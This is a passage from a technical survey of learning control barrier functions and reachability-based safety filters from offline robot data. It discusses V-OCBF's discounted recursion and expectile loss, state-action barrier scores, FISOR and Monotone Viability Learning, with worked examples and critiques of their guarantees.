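The equation sets the smaller of two quantities to zero, so neither is negative and at least one is zero. This means that B never exceeds the current margin l, that at every state some action keeps B from falling, and that where B is below l, the best action holds B constant. The braking car's function d − v²/2 has these properties, since full braking holds it constant and it equals the margin d once the car has stopped.

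This is stronger than the barrier condition, which lets B fall at a limited rate, so a solution satisfies the barrier condition for any choice of κ and the filter can use it directly. Choi, Lee and colleagues proposed combining reachability and barrier functions in this way in 2021 and called the result a control barrier-value function, but computing one requires the dynamics and a grid over the state space.

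To remove f and g, Tayal and colleagues replace the rate of change of B with its change over one time step:

min{ max over u of (B(x′) − B(x))/Δt, l(x) − B(x) } = 0

Dividing by the positive number Δt cannot change whether the smaller term is zero, so Δt can go. Adding B(x) to both sides then gives the recursion

B(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of B(x′) }

A state's score is the lower of its own margin and the best score reachable in one step. Suppose a machine must pass through states with margins 3, 2, −1 and 2, then stay in the last one. Working backwards, we get a score of 2 for the last state and −1 for each of the other three, because each of those three is, or leads to, the state with a violation of depth 1.

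The dynamics still enter through x′, which the log contains for the recorded action. The invariance claim in V-OCBF also follows from the recursion. If B(x) is zero or more, then the right-hand side is too, so some action leads to a state with B(x′) ≥ 0. Tayal and colleagues call this a one-step forward-invariance guarantee and limit it to an ideal setting without learning or approximation errors.

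### Trivial solutions and the discount

The recursion has too many solutions. If c is a constant no larger than the smallest margin anywhere, then B = c satisfies it at every state, because min{l(x), c} is c. When the log contains violations, such a constant is negative, and the filter would treat every state as unsafe. When the log contains none, a positive constant also fits all the data, and the filter would treat every state as safe. Castañeda and colleagues solved this second problem with manufactured negative examples.

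A constant c satisfies the continuous-time inequality as printed, because its rate of change is zero and l − c is not negative, although Tayal and colleagues write that it fails. A condition on time rules it out. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the fuller version, in which the value also depends on how much time remains and must equal l when none remains. In discrete time, this means starting with B = l and applying the recursion repeatedly, which gives the worst margin over one step, then two, then three. A neural network starts from random weights, and the recursion does not correct for this different starting point.

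The spurious solutions are conservative because they underestimate the reachability value. If B solves the recursion exactly, then at each state some action leads to a score at least as high. Under those actions the score never falls, and the margin is never below the score, so from a starting state x the margin never drops below B(x). The true worst margin is therefore at least B(x), which makes the reachability value the largest solution.

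Tayal and colleagues remove the spurious solutions with a device from *Bridging Hamilton–Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues. They train B towards a discounted target,

(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of B(x′) }

with γ slightly below 1 (0.99 in V-OCBF). *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), which applies the same equation to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends now, and only the current margin counts.

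A constant function is no longer a solution, because the target changes with l(x) from state to state. The discount also makes the update a contraction. If two candidate functions differ by at most 1 at every state, their targets differ by at most γ, because taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges a difference. With γ = 0.99, 459 full updates shrink any initial difference to less than 1% of its size. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) had already used discounting to obtain a unique solution and suggested it as a way to learn reachable sets for systems with unknown dynamics.

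### An expectile in place of the maximum

The target still contains a maximum over actions, but the dataset usually records only one action per state. If B(x′) at the recorded next state replaces that maximum, ordinary regression estimates only the average safety of the behaviour policy. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the region where a particular policy stays safe from the largest region where any policy could, which always contains the first. Averaging over logged actions can even hide the behaviour policy's best choices, because it mixes them with the worst.

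Expectile regression moves the estimate towards the best logged outcomes. Let y be the target minus the current estimate. The loss is

|τ − 1(y < 0)| · y²

where 1(y < 0) equals 1 when y is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is the expectile level (in the conservative penalty, the same letter stood for a temperature). At τ = 0.5 both signs get the same weight and the result is the mean. At τ = 0.9 an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the minimum moves up.

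Suppose that from some state, braking leads to a target of 1 and driving on leads to −1. If the log contains each action equally often, the mean is 0 and the 0.9 expectile is 0.8, close to the true maximum of 1. If only one record in ten shows braking, the mean is −0.8 and the 0.9 expectile is 0. Raising τ to 0.99 brings the expectile to 0.83. An expectile therefore approximates the maximum, but how closely depends on how often the behaviour policy took the good action. Computing it requires B only at next states in the log, so there is no search over actions that could exploit an overestimate.

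Tayal and colleagues measured the effect of τ on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle, using training data from random steering. The share of safe episodes rose from 96.5% at τ = 0.5 to 98.3% at τ = 0.99. The gain is small because the averaged barrier already worked well. They write that the barrier becomes more conservative near danger as τ rises, but their plots show the unsafe region shrinking, which is what the loss should do.

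On simulated walking robots with a speed limit, the same change mattered much more. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

| τ | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 565 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| 0.7 | 640 / 0 | 181 / 0 | 127 / 0 |
| 0.9 | 792 / 0 | 680 / 0 | 770 / 0 |
| 0.99 | 735 / 0.02 | 583 / 0.05 | 527 / 0.27 |

Hopper earned about eight times as much reward at 0.9 as at 0.5, with no cost at either setting. At 0.5, the barrier reflects the average logged action, which made the filter block a lot of harmless movement. At 0.99, reward fell on all three robots and cost appeared, so Tayal and colleagues used 0.9 for these tasks.

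### The model in the filter

After training B, Tayal and colleagues still need f and g for the filter's quadratic program. They fit both to the logged data by minimising squared prediction error, using the same one-step model as Tabbara and Sibai. The filter uses κ(B) = B and includes a slack variable.

They deliberately keep the model out of barrier training. With a model, a program could compute the maximum in the recursion by trying many actions and predicting where each leads, but most of those actions would be missing from the log. The maximum would then favour the action whose safety the model overestimated most. The model can be just as wrong at deployment, but an error then affects one decision instead of entering B and spreading to earlier states through the recursion. In their tests, the learned model was almost as safe as the true equations.

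A less obvious weakness is that training fits the values of B, while the filter uses its slope. Suppose the true B rises by 1 per unit of distance from an obstacle, and the network's error is only 0.01 but changes from −0.01 to +0.01 over a distance of 0.02. The error in the slope is then 1, as large as the slope itself, so the filter may compute no benefit from moving away. V-OCBF uses networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, so their slope jumps from one piece to the next. The V-OCBF loss does not limit the size of these jumps and has no counterpart to the slope limit of Robey and colleagues or the smoothness term of Tabbara and Sibai.

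### What the discount does to forward invariance

The one-line invariance argument applies to the undiscounted recursion, but Tayal and colleagues train on the discounted target and do not calculate how far the two differ. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, assume a perfect network, deterministic dynamics and a true maximum over actions, so any failure they reveal is due to the discount alone.

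Consider a state with margin l from which a violation of depth m is unavoidable in exactly k steps, and suppose the margin stays at l until then. The state at the violation has value −m. One step earlier the value is

(1 − γ) l − γ m

because the minimum selects the worse next state. Two steps earlier it is (1 − γ) l + γ[(1 − γ) l − γ m] = (1 − γ²) l − γ² m, and in general

B = (1 − γ^k) l − γ^k m

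The correct value is −m for every k. With the discount, the value rises towards l as the violation gets further away, and it becomes positive once γ^k is less than l/(l + m). For γ = 0.99 and l = m, this happens at k = 69, so the learned barrier would classify a machine that is certain to fail in 69 steps as safe. If the margin before the failure is ten times its depth, the value becomes positive at k = 10.

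The duration of 69 steps depends on the time step of the logged data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, writes the discount as γ = e^(−λΔt), where λ is a rate per unit of time, so keeping γ fixed while the time step changes alters the discount per second. V-OCBF uses γ = 0.99 throughout, although 69 steps last 0.55 seconds for Hopper, with time steps of 0.008 seconds, and about 3.5 seconds for Half Cheetah, with time steps of 0.05 seconds.

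The error is largest when the margin is constant. Most physical margins shrink on the way to a failure, which makes the error smaller because the value is then a weighted average of the shrinking margins and the final depth. For the braking car 2 m from the wall, with time steps of 0.1 s and distance past the wall counted as negative, the true speed limit is 2 m/s, but the discounted recursion accepts speeds up to about 2.07 m/s. At that speed, the car still hits the wall at roughly 0.5 m/s under full braking.

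The harm done by the discount therefore depends on the quality of the margin function. A log that records only whether each step was a violation gives a flat margin, which is the damaging kind. For the walking robots, Tayal and colleagues avoid this by defining l as the speed limit minus the current speed. They chose this margin because it is continuous rather than binary, and it also reduces how much the discount can obscure an approaching violation.

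The other calculation concerns the edge of the learned safe set, where forward invariance is decided. Suppose B(x) = 0 while the margin l is still positive. The discounted recursion gives 0 = (1 − γ) l + γ B(x′), and so the best available next state has

B(x′) = −((1 − γ)/γ) l

For γ = 0.99 this is about −0.01 l. At B = 0 the discrete barrier condition requires B(x′) ≥ 0 for every η, so no action satisfies it. The learned safe set is therefore not forward invariant, even though the network solves its training equation exactly.

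The machine does not recover, even though 1% of the margin is small. While l stays positive, a negative B grows in size by a factor of at least 1/γ at each step, even under the best actions. B cannot fall below the lowest margin anywhere, so the margin must eventually become negative. Every state on this part of the edge is therefore certain to fail. The discounted safe set also contains every viable state, because putting the true value V into the discounted target gives (1 − γ) l + γV, which is never lower than V. The set is therefore the viable set plus a rim of states that are certain to fail. Discounting removes the overly cautious spurious solutions of the undiscounted recursion, but it wrongly counts the states in this rim as safe.

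The bias also affects the filter inside the safe set. Wherever B is below l, even the best action lowers B by ((1 − γ)/γ)(l − B) per step. For the simulated vehicle, with steps of 0.01 s, B falls by about 1.01(l − B) per second, while the filter with κ(B) = B permits a fall of at most B per second. No action can therefore meet the condition when B is less than about half of l. With steps of 0.05 s, the threshold is about 17% of l. Tayal and colleagues report that the slack stayed close to zero in their experiments. Either the vehicle seldom entered such states or the trained network differed noticeably from the exact solution, and their results are not enough to tell which.

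Raising γ reduces the bias, and the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.999, the constant-margin example is accepted as safe 693 steps before failure instead of 69. Learning is slower, though, because shrinking an initial error to 1% takes about 4,600 full updates instead of 459. A stricter threshold at deployment also helps a little. In the same example with γ = 0.99, requiring B ≥ 0.5 l moves the point of acceptance from 69 steps before failure to 138, but also rejects some safe states.

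Another option is to put the discount inside the minimum, so that the value is the smallest of l(x_0), γ l(x_1), γ² l(x_2) and so on. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses this form over a limited horizon. The discount is positive and doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the value is negative exactly when a violation is coming. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the discounted margins of a viable state shrink to zero, so every viable state has a value of zero and the filter would have no slope to use there. A fixed horizon avoids this problem, but it also makes the discount unnecessary for convergence.

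El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that some discounted formulations obtain a contraction by changing the meaning of the reachability value. They propose an update whose solution keeps the boundary in the right place, and in their numerical experiments its zero level sets match those of a Hamilton–Jacobi solver. V-OCBF predates this work and uses the older discount.

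### Lucky outcomes

So far we have assumed that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real machines are subject to gusts, wheel slip and sensor noise, which cause a separate problem for the expectile loss.

In the earlier reading of the ten records, one with a target of 1 and nine with −1, the good record showed an action that always works, so the right score was 1. The same targets could also arise if all ten drivers took the same action and one was helped by a gust of wind. That action fails nine times out of ten, but the expectile loss depends only on the targets, so at τ = 0.99 it gives 0.83 in both cases. V-OCBF regresses on next states without regard to which action led to them, so it cannot distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome.

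The recursion can repeat this mistake at every step. For example, a robot on an icy ledge might have a margin of 1 and only one available action, which keeps it on the ledge with probability 0.95 and sends it over the edge, to a state of value −1, with probability 0.05. It would fall after 20 steps on average and have about a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the fixed point of the V-OCBF update is −0.66 at τ = 0.5, 0.27 at τ = 0.9 and 0.90 at τ = 0.99, so the ledge counts as safe at the two higher settings.

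*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), the source of the expectile idea in V-OCBF, describes the same problem, that a large target may come from a "lucky" sample rather than a good action. Its method therefore learns two functions. It fits a Q-function of state and action by ordinary squared-error regression, which averages over the random outcomes of each action. It then estimates the state's value as an expectile of the Q-values over logged actions, so the estimate is optimistic about the choice of action but not about the random outcomes.

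In the ten-record example, the Q-value in the gust case is −0.8, and the expectile over that single action is also −0.8. In the braking case, the Q-values are 1 and −1, and the 0.99 expectile is still 0.83. On the icy ledge, the score becomes −0.66 for any τ.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this arrangement to learn safety offline from extreme driving data. It regresses an action-value function onto the discounted reachability target with a squared loss, then takes the expectile across actions. It also gives more weight to states whose current score is near zero, where a small error changes the classification. V-OCBF is simpler because it has no separate action-value function and trains only one network for the barrier.

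However, an action can be unsafe even if its average outcome is safe. An action that gives a margin of 1 nine times out of ten and a violation of depth 1 otherwise has a mean of 0.8, despite a 10% chance of failure. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also averages over next states in its discounted recursion for random dynamics. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) show what a condition on the average can guarantee. If the expected next score is at least (1 − η) times the current one, and the score's random variation is limited, they can give an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. With a starting score of 1, η = 0, a standard deviation of at most 0.05 per step and no single shortfall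 above 0.5, their formula bounds this probability at 27% over 100 steps, which is a much weaker guarantee than forward invariance.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) goes to the opposite extreme. Its barrier scores state–action pairs by a similar recursion, but an observed violation adds the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, so a single violation permanently marks the pair as unsafe, however many safe outcomes came before. This suits a learner that must be safe with probability 1. Applied to V-OCBF's problem, it would rule out almost every action, since most logged actions on a real machine have some small chance of causing a violation.

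Tayal and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. A strict maximum over recorded outcomes is brittle, they say, because a disturbance can occasionally produce an optimistic next state, and they present the expectile as the robust alternative. They attribute the higher cost at τ = 0.99 on the walking robots to random transitions in the public datasets. That is plausible, but network error could produce the same pattern, because the loss favours high scores whether they come from error or luck. An expectile of 0.9 is less sensitive to luck than a maximum but more sensitive than a mean.

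Their test of robustness to noise adds random disturbances to the filtered action at deployment, after the barrier has learned from simulated data without disturbances, so it does not test the lucky-outcome problem. Testing that would require noise in the logged data. They acknowledge that the barrier is not a formally verified certificate and that training does not account for adversarial disturbances or worst-case model errors.

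## Learning a safety score for each action so that no model is needed

The filter of Tayal and colleagues still needs f and g. A score for the state and action together, Q(x, u), removes that need. During training, the next state comes from the log, and the network learns how good that outcome was.

Take the robot near the wall, with time steps of 0.1 s, B = d and η = 0.1. Score each action by how much room it leaves in the barrier condition:

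Q(x, u) = B(x′) − (1 − η) B(x)

A record that starts 2 m from the wall scores 1.95 − 1.8 = 0.15 if it ends at 1.95 m and 0.1 if it ends at 1.9 m. A network fitted to enough such records approximates 0.2 − 0.1u at a starting distance of 2 m. This score reaches zero at u = 2 m/s, the same limit that the filter computed earlier from the equations of motion. Fitting the network doesn't require the equation d′ = d − 0.1u, because the recorded distances already reflect it.

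### State–action control barrier functions

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, define a state–action control barrier function as a score Q paired with a set of states S. In the sign used here, the pair must meet three conditions:

1. S is not empty, and l(x) ≥ 0 at every state in S.
2. At every state in S, some permitted action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
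3. From any state in S, every permitted action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to a state in S.

Suppose the machine starts in S and the filter passes only actions with Q ≥ 0. Condition 2 guarantees that such an action exists, and condition 3 guarantees that it leads to another state in S, where the same reasoning applies. S is therefore forward invariant, and by condition 1 no state along the way violates the constraint. The filter may choose any action that passes, such as the one nearest to u_ref.

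The wall score above meets the three conditions with S as the region where B ≥ 0. He and colleagues build a different score from a known barrier function:

Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), B(x′)/(1 − η) }

The sign of the second score depends only on whether the current margin and the next B are non-negative. At 2 m from the wall, it allows any speed up to 20 m/s, including 3 m/s. Both scores keep the robot from passing through the wall, but only the first slows it down gradually.

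Once they have a valid B, He and colleagues compute their score for each recorded transition and fit a network to the results. The same step could turn the B that Tayal and colleagues learn into an action score, so their filter would no longer need f and g. Any errors in that B would carry over to the score.

If no B is available, reinforcement learning can find Q directly. The equation is the recursion from V-OCBF with the action moved inside the score:

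Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

This equation also has many solutions. He and colleagues prove that any solution that is non-negative somewhere meets the three conditions, and that the largest solution is the one belonging to the viable set. They therefore add a loss term that pushes all scores up, the opposite of Tabbara and Sibai's conservative penalty. This term suits dense data better than patchy data, where the main danger is high scores at unfamiliar actions.

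Their remaining method starts from an expert controller that is safe from some set of starting states. It trains Q together with a state score B and requires that

- B(x) ≤ 0 outside the expert's safe region,
- Q(x, u) ≥ βB(x) inside it when u is the expert's action, with β at least 0 and below 1,
- B(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) inside it for every permitted action.

The second requirement ensures that the filter allows the expert's action, and the third keeps Q from exceeding the score of the state the action leads to. Checking the third requires data on the outcomes of actions the expert did not choose, so a log of expert driving is not enough.

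The method allows for learning errors. If the last two requirements fail by at most ε, the filter should accept actions down to Q = −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β), and the machine then stays where B ≥ −2ε/(1 − β). In a simulation of a vehicle among four obstacles, He and colleagues measured ε = 0.083 with β = 0.1, which puts the two thresholds at about −0.10 and −0.18. They had tightened the constraint by 0.2 during training to compensate for these lower thresholds. But they measured ε on the training points and used Hoeffding's inequality to extend it to all states. The inequality holds only for test points chosen independently of the trained network, so the confidence they report is probably too high.

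The reinforcement learning method has no such allowance. It corresponds to β = 1, where both thresholds become infinite, and its learning error may grow without limit if there is no discount. In the vehicle simulation, however, the method learned a safe set that was larger than the expert-based one and stayed within the constraints, with or without a discount.

He and colleagues trained this version on a million state–action pairs drawn uniformly at random. Training needs no further interaction once the samples exist, but few logs contain such a wide range of actions. They also point out that collecting such samples on a real machine would inevitably violate the constraint, and that a score over states and actions needs far more data than a score over states alone.

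### Scores learned online or with a simulator

The wall score is a one-step calculation, and an earlier method trains a critic on almost the same quantity. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a hand-designed safety index that combines distance and closing speed. They train a network to predict by how much an action meets the index's decrease condition:

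Q(x, u) = B(x′) − min(B(x) + η, 0)

For example, a robot with B = −0.5 and η = 0.05 has to reach −0.45 on the next step. If it only reaches −0.48, the action scores −0.03 and fails. The target uses only the index before and after the step, so training is plain regression and errors cannot spread recursively from state to state. The difficult part is instead designing the index by hand.

Ma and colleagues train a controller for reward and penalize it for negative scores, instead of using a filter. A second network sets the size of the penalty at each state. They trained the controller online, by trial and error. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, it violated the constraint only a few times, all early on. Three standard methods with a cost limit of zero kept violating it at a low rate. In a simulated road junction, the controller's cost rate stayed at about 0.5%,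 which Ma and colleagues attribute to simulated cars that drove into the vehicle after it had stopped.

The regression would run unchanged on a fixed log, but without the correction that online training provides. Online, the controller tries actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe, and their real outcomes correct the critic.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) learns a score with ordinary Q-learning, so standard software can train it. Each safe step gives a reward between 0 and 1, larger further from danger, and entering the unsafe set gives a penalty. A fixed penalty does not work. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 100, a crash 100 steps ahead is discounted to 37, while the rewards for the safe steps before it can add up to 63, so a state from which a crash is unavoidable can still have a positive score.

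Sue and colleagues therefore make the penalty grow with the time t of the crash, as 1/(γ^t(1 − γ)), which cancels the discount. An unavoidable crash then always outweighs the rewards earned before it, and a value of zero separates recoverable states from the rest. The filter keeps the task controller's action if that action's score is above a threshold and otherwise substitutes the highest-scoring action.

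Sue and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if Q is exact. A trained Q is not exact, so they raise the threshold above zero until the filter behaves safely. The growing penalty also makes the targets hard to fit. At γ = 0.99, it is about 15,000 for a crash at step 500, so they limit episode length to bound it. They trained the filter online, alongside the task controller, and tested it on two simulated systems and a soft robotic limb.

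A different response to inexact scores is to check them after training. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, give two conditions that are enough to make Q a valid filter:

- Wherever Q(x, u) ≥ 0, the margin l(x) is at least zero.
- Wherever Q(x, u) ≥ 0, some action u′ at the next state has Q(x′, u′) ≥ 0.

They point out that a Q trained with the usual discount fails to meet the requirements of a valid filter, so they use it only as a starting point. A search program looks for state–action pairs that break either condition, and further training lowers the score at those pairs. These two steps repeat until the search finds no such pairs.

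With an ordinary network, the repairs left no part of the safe set that the program could verify on any of four small tasks. Li and colleagues replaced the network with the product of two smaller ones, one that takes the state and one that takes the state and the action. They reasoned that, over a short step, the change in B contains the term ∇B · g(x)u, a function of the state multiplied by the action, which a plain network represents poorly. The product network had fewer than half as many parameters, and its verified share was between 47% and 69% on the four tasks.

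The resulting filter needs no model, but verifying it requires the equations of motion, because the search program has to compute x′ for arbitrary states and actions. With only logged data, one could check the two conditions at the recorded transitions but could not prove that they hold anywhere else.

### FISOR

The first of these scores to come from a fixed log is FISOR, the method that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduced. It trains two safety networks: Q(x, u) and a feasibility value V(x), which estimates the best Q among the logged actions at x. A state is feasible if V(x) ≥ 0. The target for Q is the discounted one from V-OCBF, with V(x′) in place of the maximum:

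(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), V(x′) }

As in implicit Q-learning, a squared loss fits Q to this target, and V is an expectile of Q over logged actions. Zheng and colleagues call this a reversed expectile because lower values are safer in their sign convention.

Zheng and colleagues combine this with a policy objective that changes with the state. Where the state is feasible, the policy maximises reward among actions with Q ≥ 0. Where it is not, a violation is coming anyway, so the policy ignores reward and reduces the violation as far as it can. In both regions it has to stay close to the behaviour policy. This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of each action by a weight:

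| State | Action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| V(x) ≥ 0 | Q(x, u) ≥ 0 | exp(α₁ × reward advantage) |
| V(x) ≥ 0 | Q(x, u) < 0 | 0 |
| V(x) < 0 | Any | exp(α₂ × (Q(x, u) − V(x))) |

The reward advantage is the action's estimated total reward minus the estimated best total reward from that state, and the constants α₁ and α₂ set how far the policy may depart from the log. Suppose that at a feasible state the log contains braking, swerving and driving on in equal shares, with reward advantages of −1, 0.5 and 1, and that only driving on has a negative Q. With α₁ = 1 the weights are 0.37, 1.65 and 0, so the policy brakes 18% of the time, swerves 82% of the time and never drives on, even though driving on has the highest reward advantage.

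The weights change abruptly at the edge of the feasible region, and the good actions at one state may be far apart, such as swerving left or right. Zheng and colleagues therefore represent the policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. They prove that multiplying each logged action's training loss by its weight yields a model that samples from the exact solution. The safety networks, reward networks and policy can be trained separately, so errors in the policy cannot affect the scores.

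At deployment, FISOR draws 16 actions from the diffusion model and takes the one with the highest Q. All 16 resemble logged actions, for which Q is most reliable.

Experiments with parts of the method removed support the two-part objective. When Zheng and colleagues gave zero weight to infeasible states, cost rose on all six car-navigation tasks they tested, in one case from 0.33 to 5.46 times the allowed limit. Without training data for recovery, the policy did nothing useful once it strayed. Replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary Gaussian policy also raised cost on all six tasks.

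Zheng and colleagues describe FISOR as enforcing a hard constraint, meaning no violations. That guarantee follows only if Q and V are exact, and their trained policies still incurred some cost on 19 of 26 benchmark tasks.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows the FISOR recipe and sets the margin l to 1 when the logged cost is zero and −25 when it is not. This may make the scores less accurate, because discounting works worst with flat margins like this one. Using −25 for violations instead of −1 helps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted score wrongly accepts a doomed state only if the violation is at least 325 steps away, compared with 69 steps for −1.

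Keswani and colleagues' own method, FOCAL, keeps these safety scores but changes how the policy uses them. They show that the exponential weights magnify errors. With α₁ = 3, for example, overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the action's weight by 4.5. FOCAL's policy instead moves its action along the slope of the reward score in feasible states and the safety score elsewhere, while a second term keeps it near the logged action. To guard against overestimates, training uses the more pessimistic of two copies of Q. The policy produces an action in one pass instead of many denoising steps, and it samples less varied actions when V is close to zero. However, the slope is also learned and has the same weakness as in V-OCBF's filter.

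### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discounted value altogether. They ask a yes/no question of each state, "can the machine stay safe for k more steps?", for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let K₀ be the set of states with no safety cost. Then

K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads into K_k with certainty

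For example, a machine might have four safe states, a, b, c and d, with one action in each. The action moves it from a to b, from b to c, and from c to a crash, but keeps it in place at d. K₀ contains all four states. K₁ excludes c, K₂ also excludes b, and K₃ also excludes a, so only d remains from then on. The method is called monotone because the sets can only shrink. Wang and Zhang prove that the limit of these sets is exactly the viable set, provided that K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the outcome varies continuously with state and action. They also assume that the cost of a transition depends only on the state it ends in.

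To learn the sets from a log, Wang and Zhang train one classifier per layer. At layer k, a transition is labelled 1 if it involved no violation and its next state is in the learned set of layer k − 1, and 0 otherwise. The average label at a state is the probability p_k(x) that the behaviour policy's action keeps the machine in the previous set without a violation. If transitions are deterministic, any positive p_k(x) proves that such an action exists. But a trained network never outputs exactly zero, so they keep a state only if its estimated probability reaches a support threshold p_min, which they set to 0.1.

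The training loss weights positive labels more heavily than negative ones, by 199 to 1 in the experiments. This makes the network sensitive to rare good actions but inflates its output. For example, a state with a true probability of 0.1 gets an output of about 0.96. A calibration step on held-out trajectories corrects this, so the threshold still corresponds to a 10% share of logged actions.

Wrongly rejecting a state does more harm than wrongly accepting one, because later layers can't restore a rejected state and its loss lowers the probabilities of all the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang therefore have layer k keep all "witnesses", recorded states followed in the log by at least k transitions without a violation, whatever the classifier's output. Without this protection, average cost on eight benchmark tasks rose and reward fell.

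Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which the learned sets are correct. Beyond the assumptions already mentioned, it requires that

- transitions are deterministic,
- there is a set C of safe states at each of which the behaviour policy has a probability of at least α of staying in C without a violation,
- at every layer, the calibrated estimate is too low by at most ε₋ and too high by at most ε₊ at every state in the previous learned set,
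- ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋.

Each learned set K̂_k then contains C and lies inside the true K_k. A state in C has a probability of at least α, so its estimate is at least α − ε₋ and it passes. A state outside K_k has no action that leads into the previous learned set, so its true probability is zero, its estimate is at most ε₊ and it fails. The same argument holds at every layer, so the final set contains C and lies inside the viable set.

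The third requirement is the hardest to meet because it must hold at every state in the set, including those far from any record, and a log cannot confirm that. The coverage condition is also strict near the edge of the viable set. At the edge of the braking car's safe region, only full braking keeps the car safe. A driver who chooses from a continuous range of braking forces will almost never brake at exactly full force, so C stops short of the edge.

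The first requirement fails when outcomes are random. The icy ledge from the previous section, where the robot stays put 95% of the time, passes a 10% threshold at every layer even though the viable set excludes it.

The test for actions is stricter. After the last layer K, Wang and Zhang train two networks on states and actions to predict whether the transition is free of violations and ends in the learned set of layer K − 1. An action's score is the lower of the two outputs, and the action passes if its score is at least 0.99. The action on the icy ledge would score 0.95 and fail.

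A separate policy proposes actions. It imitates the 20% of logged trajectories with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. If its action passes the test, the machine takes it. If not, the method adds random noise to it to produce nine more candidates, and the machine takes whichever of the ten a cost critic predicts will have the lowest cost.

This fallback is the weak point of the design, because the chosen candidate doesn't have to pass the 0.99 test and the critic estimates the cost of continuing with the behaviour policy, which may be unsafe. When the proposed action looks dangerous, the method stops using the safe sets it has learned. The combination still had a lower average cost across eight simulated robot tasks than either the imitating policy alone or always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

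### The Dubins-car test

Wang and Zhang compared their learned set with a numerical solution for a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car's state therefore has three variables, few enough to compute the viable set on a grid. The car moved at speed 1 with a maximum turn rate of 1 and had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. The dataset contained 200,000 transitions.

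They compared their method with FISOR on the same log, and with FVI, a recent reachability method that uses the true equations of motion. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the learned and reference safe sets divided by the area of their union. Each value is a mean over three training runs.

| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
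| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI (known dynamics) | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Matching a method that knows the dynamics is a strong result for one that learns only from logged data. But the errors that matter most to a safety filter are in the second column, where FISOR was the best of the three because all its mistakes were rejections of safe states.

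Discounting errs towards accepting doomed states, but it has little chance to do so in this test, so FISOR can still be cautious. The Monotone Viability Learning runs stopped after 20 to 23 layers, about two seconds of driving, and were already near their final accuracy by layer 10. The car's fate is therefore settled within about a second, far too soon for discounting to raise a doomed state's score above zero.

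Wang and Zhang say FISOR is cautious because its zero threshold does not match the true boundary. A more specific explanation is the expectile, if they kept the margin of 1 and −25. Suppose half the logged actions at a state are safe and score 1, and the other half are unsafe and score −25. The 0.9 expectile, FISOR's default, is then −1.6, so FISOR rejects the state. About 74% of the actions would have to be safe to raise V to zero, whereas 10% is enough for Monotone Viability Learning.

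The data also suited the new method. The steering in the log was either uniformly random or at one of its two limits, and a car near the edge of the viable set has to swerve as hard as possible. The behaviour policy therefore had a good chance of taking the critical action, as the recovery theorem requires. A log of ordinary careful driving would contain few such swerves. The test also evaluated only the state classifier, not the action test or the fallback, so it does not show how safely the complete controller would drive.

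### Choosing an action with a learned score

The earlier filters can use a quadratic program because their constraint is linear in the action, but the set of actions with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 can have any shape. If a car is heading straight for an obstacle, steering hard left and hard right may both satisfy this constraint while everything in between violates it. A search that starts from the proposed action of driving straight ahead can get stuck at an action that violates the constraint, or it can pick left at one step and right at the next.

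He and colleagues accept this and solve a nonlinear program at every step, which takes repeated passes through the networks. They mention an earlier method that learns linear constraints on the action directly. Those constraints would make the problem a quadratic program again, but they expect the method to be too cautious where the true boundary is curved.

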